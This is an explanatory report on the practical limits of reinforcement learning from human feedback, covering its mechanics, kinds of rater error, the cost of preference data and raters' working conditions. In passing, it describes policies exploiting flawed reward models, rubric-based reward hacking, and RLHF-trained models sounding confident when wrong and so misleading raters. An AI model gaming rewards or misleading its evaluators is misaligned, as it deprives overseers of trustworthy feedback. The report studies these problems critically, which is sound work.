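# Practical limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: cost, rater error and inconsistent implementation

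## How RLHF works and where people, money and code enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Somebody has to write the rule for that reward in advance, which is very hard for a goal like "a helpful answer". In RLHF, people instead compare the system's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward.

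*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents to play Atari games, and researchers began applying it to language models in 2019. Most people now use "RLHF" to mean the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 model that follows written instructions. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT the same way, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

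RLHF was appealing partly because it seemed economical. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations, and a person can judge a task without being especially good at it. Yet people who use RLHF often call it expensive and slow. They also complain that it depends on fallible judges and that every team implements it differently. Each complaint applies to particular steps of the process, which are easiest to see by following a single prompt.

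### One prompt through the pipeline

The prompt comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), who has built RLHF systems at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. In the prompt, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking.

The process starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, mostly from the web. It may continue a user's message instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006 with the name, then continues with stray dates and fragments of encyclopedia entries. So the developer first trains the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict these answers word by word. InstructGPT's training used about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people.

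At this stage the developer pays people to write example replies, such as a good answer to the panicking speaker. The programmer chooses the markers that separate the user's words from the model's and decides which words count in training, normally only those in the answer. The programmer also sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. For the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, the peak rate was 0.0003 in the original training on web text and 0.00001 at this stage. Developers have since replaced much of the human writing with model output. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

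Next the model produces two answers to the same prompt. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise their slides and get some sleep. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests doing one practice run and choosing the one or two most important points. A rater, also called an annotator, labeller or crowdworker in papers, reads both and records which is better. This is called a preference comparison. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, then reduced the result to a choice of one answer or the other for training.

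At this stage the developer pays for the time raters spend reading answers, and usually for a vendor to recruit and manage the raters. The programmer decides which version of the model writes the answers. Lambert recommends on-policy data, meaning comparisons of answers from the current model or a close predecessor, though he concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". If he is right, comparisons lose value as the model changes, and the developer has to collect more. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that refreshing the comparisons too often wastes information in the old ones, but waiting too long lets the model drift toward answers for which its reward is unreliable.

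### From a choice to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and the rater has supplied only a choice. The programmer therefore trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model from the demonstration stage with a small added layer that outputs one score for any prompt and answer. The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it imperfectly:

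P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive strength. σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

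Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison it reduces this quantity, the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r(chosen) is the score of the answer the rater picked, r(rejected) is the score of the other, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher, and it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses.

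Suppose the rater picked the sympathetic answer, but the untrained reward model scores it 0.5 and the blunt one 1.0. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. After training on many comparisons, the scores might be 1.4 and 0.2, which gives a gap of 1.2, a probability of 77% and a loss of 0.26. If a second rater then clicks the blunt answer by accident, the loss on that record is 1.46. The record pushes the scores about three times as hard as a correct one would, because the size of the push equals the probability the model had assigned to the other answer (0.77 against 0.23). A correct label that the model had considered equally unlikely would produce the same loss and the same push.

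A comparison also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always see that type A answers are worth 1. Type B answers are worth 10 in the 40% of cases where raters notice their merit, and look worthless in the rest. Raters therefore prefer A in most comparisons, although B is worth at least 4 on average.

This stage involves no raters, and the money goes to computing and engineers' time. The programmer still has to decide how to handle ties, how to weight several comparisons of the same prompt, and whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one, as it did in Meta's Llama 2. Most teams train on the data only once, to keep the reward model from memorising it. According to Lambert, best practices for training reward models are not strongly established and vary with the application.

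### From a score to a changed model

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The score is never the whole reward, though, because the programmer subtracts a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

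training reward = r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is that answer's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that its starting version gave. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting version. The term in brackets, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense.

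The choice of β can decide which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the sympathetic answer scores 1.4 and has become about 400 times as likely as it was at the start, which makes the term in brackets 6. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.1. With β at 0.25, the penalty is 1.5 and the reward falls to −0.1, below the blunt answer's 0.2 if that answer's probability has not changed. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so two teams could buy the same data and train noticeably different models by setting β differently.

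People contribute prompts to the reinforcement learning stage, and they judge new answers if the developer runs another round. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. Most of the money at this stage goes to computing, because the policy generates text throughout training while the reward model and the policy's starting version stay loaded to evaluate it. Some developers avoid this setup by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Others keep the setup but have a language model compare the answers, which is called AI feedback.

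### What else trains a model in 2026

RLHF was once nearly the whole of post-training, the work that turns a base model into a finished product. Lambert now calls it "just one piece". Developers prefer verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer, for example by confirming that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that such a check costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, whereas a reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. The guide recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

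Some tasks that have no automatic check can be graded with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, and the criteria include that the answer names exactly five and that each comes from a different culture and period. A language model usually does the grading, and the results are combined into a single reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

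Rubrics bring back several of the difficulties of RLHF. They depend heavily on the quality of the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes. A policy can also learn to satisfy the rubric without improving the answer. In experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when a stronger grader had supplied the reward. Many recipes combine sources of reward. The final training round of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several later hybrids. Human comparisons therefore matter most today for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a check,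 where a rater's mistakes are also hardest to prove.

### Five things that go by the name of annotator error

A rater at the end of a long shift may click the blunt answer when they meant to pick the sympathetic one, a mistake they would correct if shown the pair again. Casper and colleagues attribute such mistakes to boredom, fading attention and time pressure, and add that paying raters per item gives them an incentive to cut corners. They also warn that raters' mistakes can be biased in the same direction, in which case hiring more raters does not average them out.

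Being careful doesn't help raters who lack the ability to judge an answer. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Slower work and better pay, the usual remedies for careless mistakes, would do little about this, but expert raters or better tools might help.

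When a persuasive answer misleads a rater, the mistake looks similar to a careless one in the data, but the answer helped cause it. Language models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and raters tend to approve of confidence. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever they approved, so this problem can get worse as training goes on. The rate of careless mistakes should stay roughly the same unless working conditions change.

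Raters can disagree without either being wrong. For example, one may prefer a blunt answer because it is short, while another prefers a sympathetic one because it is kind. The Bradley-Terry loss nevertheless treats the minority's choice the same way as a misclick. According to Casper and colleagues, three early RLHF projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%, among raters or between raters and researchers. These rates are weak evidence of rater error unless someone separates mistakes from legitimate disagreements.

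Finally, a rater may have no settled opinion. To illustrate how noisy preference data can be, Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers with very similar content that he was once asked to choose between. He also cites research showing that the visual display of options influences people's choices, and notes that preferences may shift over a long run of labelling. If the scale has no option for a tie, a rater without a settled opinion must still favour one answer. The same rater might favour the other a week later without being wrong either time, so a quality check has no correct answer to compare against.

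Strictly, only slips, failures to judge and misled judgements are rater errors, because they conflict with a checkable fact or with what the same person would conclude after more careful work. Label noise is a broader term for any recorded choice that differs from the one the training method assumes is right, whatever the cause.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones. Better practice can ease a fundamental problem, but overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They call the distinction "soft" and give a sentence or two of reasoning for each label, so the labels are expert judgements rather than findings.

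Casper and colleagues classify careless mistakes as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, although nothing will eliminate them. They also classify difficulty in optimizing the policy, the source of many complaints about implementation, as tractable. They consider people's inability to judge hard answers fundamental, because human ability has limits, and the risk of people being misled fundamental too. They also call disagreement among people fundamental, but their appendix describes it as a limitation of AI alignment in general, which is hard to reconcile with defining fundamental problems as those that require moving away from RLHF. They have no separate entry for unsettled opinions. The closest is the difficulty of representing one person's changing, context-dependent values with a reward function, which they mark as fundamental but marginal.

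The trade-off between cost and quality is also fundamental on their list, since budgets are finite and good feedback, for instance on long conversations, takes more effort. Careless mistakes are classed as tractable because a known remedy exists, though a team may not be able to afford it. Suppose a developer can buy 30,000 judgements from raters who are each right 75% of the time. The developer can label 30,000 pairs once, or label 10,000 pairs three times and take the majority vote, which would be right about 84% of the time if the raters' mistakes were independent. The second plan reduces errors but covers only a third as many pairs. A fundamental trade-off can still have little effect in practice. A developer who replaced RLHF with rubrics written by paid experts would face the same trade-off.

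### Measured, estimated and anecdotal

The evidence on the size of these problems is very uneven in quality. A claim is measured if someone has published both the study's design and its data, so others can check the result. It is estimated if someone has calculated it from assumptions, like the 84% above, which holds only if raters don't make the same mistakes. It is anecdotal if it rests on the report of a person involved.

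This report grades individual claims rather than whole sources. Lambert's textbook contains derivations that anyone can verify, but it also puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at "on the order of $1 or higher", sometimes above $10 per prompt. He has worked in the field for years and may well be right, but he gives no invoices or survey to support the figure, so it is anecdotal. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. At one comparison per prompt, Lambert's prices would put the labels at somewhere between $33,000 and $330,000, though this estimate is only as reliable as those prices.

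## What human feedback costs: prices, pay and company revenue

Lambert bases his price of $1 or more for a piece of preference data on his experience of the market. Other evidence comes from research teams' estimates of what they spent per comparison, job advertisements that state an hourly rate, and reports of labelling companies' revenue. These figures measure different things and are easy to confuse.

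### The price of one comparison

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each preference pair labelled by a person cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The paper describes a family of reward models built at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. Fewer than 20 trained raters did the labelling, and some of the authors helped without pay. Each pair took from ten seconds to five minutes. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort lasted roughly nine months.

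Nine months at that pace would produce between 78,000 and 117,000 labels. If the price estimate is right, the human labels cost between $8,000 and $82,000 in total, which is not much for a project of this kind. But the work was slow. Even at the full five minutes per pair, 3,000 pairs would have taken 250 hours a week, about what six people can do full-time, so a team of nearly 20 could have worked much faster. Some of the delay probably came from the procedure, which ran in eight rounds. In each round, the researchers retrained the reward model, looked for pairs it got wrong, and chose similar pairs to label next.

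Several features of the project kept the price down. The raters judged existing answers from public datasets, so the price does not include generating new ones. They prioritized pairs in which one answer was objectively better and discarded any pair they could not decide. Language models had already checked many of the factual answers. Comparisons that depend on tone or taste would probably take longer and cost more, and developers still need people most for those comparisons.

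Cheap labels can also be poor value. In one experiment, the same raters labelled three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the score reached 72.1. With a full protocol, which let raters check claims using search engines and language models, it reached 74.2. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from bare comparisons may not be real. Looking up facts usually takes longer than picking the answer that reads better, so the most helpful labels were presumably also the most expensive.

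Liu and colleagues also set out a sample budget of $50,000. Spent entirely on human labels at an assumed $0.50 each, it buys 100,000 labels, which they consider enough to train a strong reward model. Their alternative spends half the money on 50,000 human labels and the rest on cheaper machine labels. The sums in this second plan don't add up, because the first 500,000 machine labels use up the remaining $25,000 and the plan includes several million more pairs. Even so, the budget shows that an experienced team thinks a small, competitive reward model needs tens of thousands of dollars' worth of human labels.

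### From hourly pay to a price

Few teams publish a price per comparison, but many companies advertise what they pay raters by the hour. A simple formula connects the two:

price per comparison = (hourly pay × minutes ÷ 60) × raters per pair × mark-up

The mark-up is what the developer pays divided by what the rater receives. It is 1 if the developer employs raters directly, ignoring management costs. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays them about two thirds of its revenue, which implies a mark-up of about 1.5. The Information, an American technology news site, took the two-thirds share from a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) summarised its report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

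AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* reported a median advertised rate for AI training work of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. At that rate, a one-minute comparison costs 83 cents and a five-minute comparison $4.17, before any mark-up. Skywork's highest estimate of $0.70 would pay for 50 seconds of work. With Mercor's mark-up, Lambert's $1 would pay for 48 seconds and his $10 for eight minutes, so his prices are at least consistent with advertised pay.

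That median covers translators, programmers and people who record data for robots as well as raters. A "Prompt & Response Evaluator" role at the company micro1 is closer to rating work. The job page *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* on the same site lists it at $40 to $70 an hour. That range includes the general median, but it comes from a single advertisement.

Rates also depend heavily on who is hiring. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares what platforms offer for similar work. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour in early December 2026, while Volga Partners advertised $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. Counting roles in every country, the lowest median in law, medicine and finance falls to $12. The site checks public job boards every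 hour and publishes its figures, so these rates count as measured, but they are advertised rates, not what raters take home.

Unpaid time can greatly reduce a rater's real hourly pay. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that the platform Outlier mostly did not pay them for training and meetings. Counting that time, a language worker in Portugal estimated the real rate at around $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States estimated less than $5. These two estimates are anecdotal, but they show how a buyer can get a cheap comparison without anyone working quickly, because the rater absorbs part of the cost.

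Experts cost more. In October 2026 recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and $120 to software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts the average rate at Mercor that month at $110 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms recruiting specialized professionals at $100 an hour or more. A round figure of $100 an hour for an expert therefore seems reasonable, although advertised rates don't show how many hours of work anyone gets.

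### The bill for 100,000 comparisons

The table gives the cost of four plans for a developer who wants preference comparisons for 100,000 pairs of answers. The second and third plans use an estimate of $0.67 per label by Harrison Lee and colleagues.

| Plan | Cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair, at Skywork's lowest estimate | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| One rater per pair, at $0.67 | $0.67 | $67,000 |
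| Three raters per pair, at $0.67 each | $2.01 | $201,000 |
| One expert per pair, 15 minutes at $100 an hour | $25.00 | $2,500,000 |

The most expensive plan costs 250 times as much as the cheapest, and most of the difference comes from time. A generalist on $50 an hour who also spent 15 minutes on each pair would still cost $1.25 million. The expert's higher wage only doubles the bill, while spending 15 minutes per pair instead of one multiplies it by 15. The cost of RLHF therefore depends largely on how long a person needs to tell which answer is better. A minute may be enough to choose between a cheerful and a blunt reply to a nervous speaker, but it is not enough to compare two long legal memos. At $400 an hour, spending 15 minutes on each pair of memos would bring the total to $10 million.

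The table leaves out several costs. If the developer hires the experts through a company with Mercor's mark-up, the last plan costs $3.75 million. The developer must also pay for writing instructions, training raters, checking their work, and pairs that raters give up on. It may also need new comparisons as the model changes. Five rounds of 100,000 comparisons at $0.67 each would cost $335,000, and the developer could not order the later rounds in advance because the answers to compare would not exist yet.

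Time also limits the plans. At Skywork's pace, 100,000 labels would take 33 to 50 weeks. The expert plan needs 25,000 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for 20 lawyers. A vendor with thousands of contractors could finish sooner, but then more people would have to learn the instructions and apply them consistently.

Early RLHF projects bought data on a similar or larger scale. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Ranking makes each comparison cheaper. A rater on $50 an hour who takes ten minutes to rank four answers costs $8.33 per prompt but only $1.39 per comparison. Some comparisons add little, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has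 already implied that A beats C.

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. These would cost between $140,000 and $980,000 at Skywork's prices, and between $1.4 million and $14 million at Lambert's $1 to $10 per comparison. Both ranges are estimates that apply later prices to an older dataset, not figures for what Meta paid. The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its cost.

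### Comparing a whole industry with its computing bill

Some writers instead start with the total that AI companies pay for human data. The best-known example is Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up estimates of 2024 revenue for the major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They then added up publicly reported computing costs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

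The two totals do not cover the same activity. A labelling company's revenue includes everything it sells to every customer. Only some of it comes from preference comparisons, and only some comes from work on the models Zhu and Kang list. If those models accounted for less than about a third of the labelling companies' revenue, computing would be the larger cost by Zhu and Kang's own figures.

Zhu and Kang explain in footnotes that the computing total covers only the final training runs and excludes both the construction of computing infrastructure and earlier research. Developers run many experiments before a final run and buy data for those too, so the comparison counts the data for these experiments but not the computing. Vendor revenue omits any raters whom developers employ themselves, which makes labelling look less expensive than it was. But most of the omissions make labelling look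 more expensive relative to computing.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They caution that the 88-fold increase is largely due to Mercor, which was reportedly the fastest company ever to go from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue. They don't expect such growth to last.

Mercor was too small a part of the total for its growth to have multiplied the vendors' combined revenue by anything like 88. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. Even if the vendors together took in $2 billion that year, 88-fold growth would mean they took in only $23 million in 2023, which is hard to believe of a group that included Scale AI. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a tiny firm that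 grows a hundredfold counts as much as a large one. Zhu and Kang do not give the formula, but whatever it was, the figure is not a reliable measure of growth in total spending on human data.

### What labelling companies sell

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子's summary of a report by The Information. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models. If two thirds of the revenue went to contractors, they received about $410 million in six months. These figures are second-hand and come from a document that outsiders cannot check, but they are more specific than most available figures for this industry.

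Mercor's $614 million in revenue cannot be converted into a quantity of human feedback, because Mercor does not mainly sell comparisons and the price per comparison cannot be worked out from revenue alone. That sum would buy more than 900 million comparisons at $0.67 each, about 650 times the number Meta collected for Llama 2, but only about 25 million at $25 each.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI systems, describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. After that project ended abruptly, Mercor offered her a job rating conversations between a chatbot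 and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The second job resembles the rating work in RLHF, while the first produces rubrics, but payments for both are counted in the same revenue figure.

A rubric has no natural price per comparison. If an expert spends three hours writing one for a prompt at $100 an hour, the developer pays $300 once, and a language model can then use the rubric to grade any number of the policy's answers to that prompt. A preference comparison also has uses beyond its own pair, because the reward model generalizes from it, but a rater has to read two particular answers to produce it. Dividing a rubric's cost by the number of answers it grades gives a figure that depends on the length of training and does not measure the price of human judgement.

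Pay for expert work is also hard to attribute to training. *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes an advertisement offering financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to design, test and refine AI systems, including auditing how a model builds a portfolio and plans retirement withdrawals. An adviser may write problems, correct answers or look for failures, and some of this work only tests a finished model and is never used in training. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody names evaluation as a central part of what his company, Mercor, offers both AI laboratories and other businesses.

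Training environments are even less like preference data. They are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of office software, in which a model practises a task and a program checks whether it succeeded. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs these environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Engineers do much of the work of building an environment, and a model can practise in it indefinitely. If developers move money from comparisons to environments, vendor revenue may keep rising while spending on RLHF falls.

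### Labelling and computing in single projects

A fairer test would compare labelling and computing costs within one project. Zhu and Kang try this with two models whose developers reported the computing cost of reinforcement learning. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns plain-language questions into database queries, used about 600 samples and $360 of computing.

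The labelling costs in both cases are estimates, not actual bills. Zhu and Kang assume that each sample would cost $100 if a person produced it, which is about an hour of an expert's time. At that price, labelling would have cost 28 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. They add that labelling would still cost more than computing at a tenth of that price, which is correct, but a simple preference comparison costs $1 or less. The next table repeats the calculation with Skywork's prices.

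| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 140,000 | 600 |
| Reported computing cost | $500,000 | $360 |
| Labelling at $100 per sample | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Labelling at $0.10 to $0.70 per sample | $14,000 to $98,000 | $60 to $420 |
| Price per sample at which the two costs are equal | $3.57 | $0.60 |

If each label is priced as a quick comparison, computing clearly costs more than labelling for MiniMax-M1, and the two costs are close for SkyRL-SQL. Neither model was trained mainly on preference comparisons, so the lower prices, like the $100, are not a record of real spending. Whether labelling or computing costs more depends almost entirely on the assumed price. Labelling easily costs more when an expert has to work out a correct answer from scratch, but it may cost much less when a generalist clicks on the better of two short replies.

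Skywork's project allows a rough comparison of labelling and computing costs for preference data. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on 64 Nvidia H800 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the $50,000 in their sample labelling budget would pay for all 64 chips for about 16 days. Computing for RLHF as a whole would cost more, because it also includes the reinforcement learning stage.

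## Accounts from buyers, raters and a deployed model

A price per comparison doesn't show how much usable data a developer gets for the money. The best public evidence on that comes from people who have bought human feedback, worked as raters, or released a model trained on it. Most of this evidence is anecdotal.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

In his textbook, Lambert describes how a developer buys preference data, using a small contract of about $500,000 as an example. He doesn't name a buyer or a vendor, so the sum is only an experienced person's idea of a typical deal. He describes part of the buying process in the first person in *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay about companies that sell human data, published on his blog, Interconnects.

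The developer first has to find a vendor. According to Lambert, vendors can't organize enough raters to meet demand, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. A newcomer may have to wait, though vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The textbook also mentions vendors that failed to deliver until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert says in the essay that he heard of such cases from others, so they are weaker evidence than his own purchases.

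The buyer and the vendor then agree on written instructions, which set priorities and cover awkward cases in detail. For the panicking speaker, they might have to settle whether a kind answer should rank above a shorter one, and whether it still should if it contains a mistake. They also have to agree on dates, because raters who can judge mathematics or code are in such demand that the buyer must book them weeks ahead.

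In Lambert's example, the comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The two sides spend the first weeks working out more exactly what to collect and how. Lambert expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

Lambert gives no discard rate, but discarding batches could raise the cost of usable data considerably. For example, if a buyer pays $500,000 for six equal batches (about $83,000 each) and discards the first two, each usable comparison costs 50% more than the contract suggests.

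Lambert's team at Hugging Face bought six weeks of comparisons in its first attempt at using human preferences, and saw no meaningful gains on its evaluations. He blames the team's lack of preparation. In the last weeks, the team had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. His account is good evidence that a purchase can fail, because he was there and the story reflects poorly on him. It is weaker evidence of why this one failed, because nobody reran the project with a better-prepared team or different raters. His remark that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably go unused is a guess.

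### Why comparisons go stale and a late start is hard to make up

Old comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Suppose half of a model's answers to the panicking speaker are blunt and half are sympathetic. If the developer draws pairs at random, half will set a blunt answer against a sympathetic one, and a quarter will contain two sympathetic answers. The raters prefer sympathy, and after a round of training 95% of the model's answers are sympathetic. Now 90% of new pairs contain two sympathetic answers, and the useful question is which gives better advice. Only a quarter of the old comparisons help answer that question, and those compare answers in the old model's style. The raters' old choices are still correct, so better quality control would not help, but they provide little training information about the answers the reward model now has to score.

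How quickly this happens in practice is unclear. Lambert cites a 2025 paper on testing reward models, by S. Malik and colleagues, as showing that data from the model's own family matters for RLHF. He also points to the repeated rounds of RLHF at Meta and Anthropic. These show that both companies thought fresh comparisons were worth buying, but not how much worse their models would have been with old ones.

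A developer who isn't ready on time can't always postpone the work. Lambert says vendors assign raters weeks or months ahead, much as AI laboratories schedule jobs on their computing clusters. If the developer's training code breaks in the first week, the raters may already be booked on another project for the seventh week.

Hiring more people later doesn't fully solve the problem either. A developer who loses the first three weeks could double the number of raters in the last three and collect the same number of comparisons, but the model would have half as many weekly chances to train on one batch before generating the answers for the next. The extra raters would also need calibration. Lambert notes that written demonstrations are easier to schedule because they don't depend on the current model's answers.

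### What raters report about their work

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides the broadest recent evidence on working conditions in the United States. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Some employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such a target said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

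The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The sample also includes search raters, content writers and others whose work may have nothing to do with RLHF. The percentages for these 160 people therefore can't be generalized to all raters.

Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg investigation from the time of Google's Bard chatbot, in which raters sometimes had as little as three minutes for a response. Some had to check an answer against its sources. Three minutes would be tight for checking several claims against documents, though Skywork's raters judged some pairs in seconds.

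Instructions to raters can also change. According to Android Authority, which relayed a TechCrunch report, Google's contract reviewers used to be told to skip any prompt that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority treats Google's move away from this rule as a cause for concern. The rule filtered out people who could not judge an answer. Without it, a buyer might receive more labels on hard prompts but have less reason to trust them.

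Projects can also stop without notice. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, the former journalist who joined Mercor, had worked for two days when her first project paused. A few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Managers on that project never told her whose model she was training. Her next offer came with an introductory video call 45 minutes after signing, at 6.30 on a Sunday evening. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

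Layoffs and vendor closures can cause larger disruptions. Companies working for Google laid off more than 200 raters without warning in 2025, according to a WIRED article cited by Goreja (2025). *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the labelling firm Sama is winding down, according to a letter to its creditors.

Fortune (2025) covers a formal complaint alleging that workers on Google's AI had been illegally silenced about pay. Their employer, GlobalLogic, introduced a policy on "social spaces" after a team leader circulated a union survey on pay and conditions. The complaint concerns workers' right to speak, so it is not evidence about the accuracy of their ratings.

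AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that such conditions produce wrong labels, writing that workers' lack of control leads to "higher-risk AI systems". Their survey measured what workers thought of their time limits and training, but not whether the workers' labels were right. The press accounts don't include such a check either.

The inference is more plausible for some conditions than for others. A rater who has too little time to check a source will probably miss some false claims. A cancelled project can leave a rater without rent money, but it doesn't change labels already recorded. It may still lower quality later if experienced raters leave and the vendor has to train new ones. Vendors also have ways of catching mistakes, such as the review by other workers on Katya's first project. Testing the inference would take an experiment in which raters judged pairs with known answers under different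 time limits or instructions.

### How often raters use chatbots

Buyers also worry that some of the human judgement they pay for comes from a chatbot. Lambert writes in Interconnects that it is increasingly hard to guarantee that none of a vendor's data comes from a language model. Futurism, citing the magazine Inc., describes internal documents from a Scale AI programme in which experts were supposed to help train Google's systems. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid. The documents concern one programme and don't show how common the problem is.

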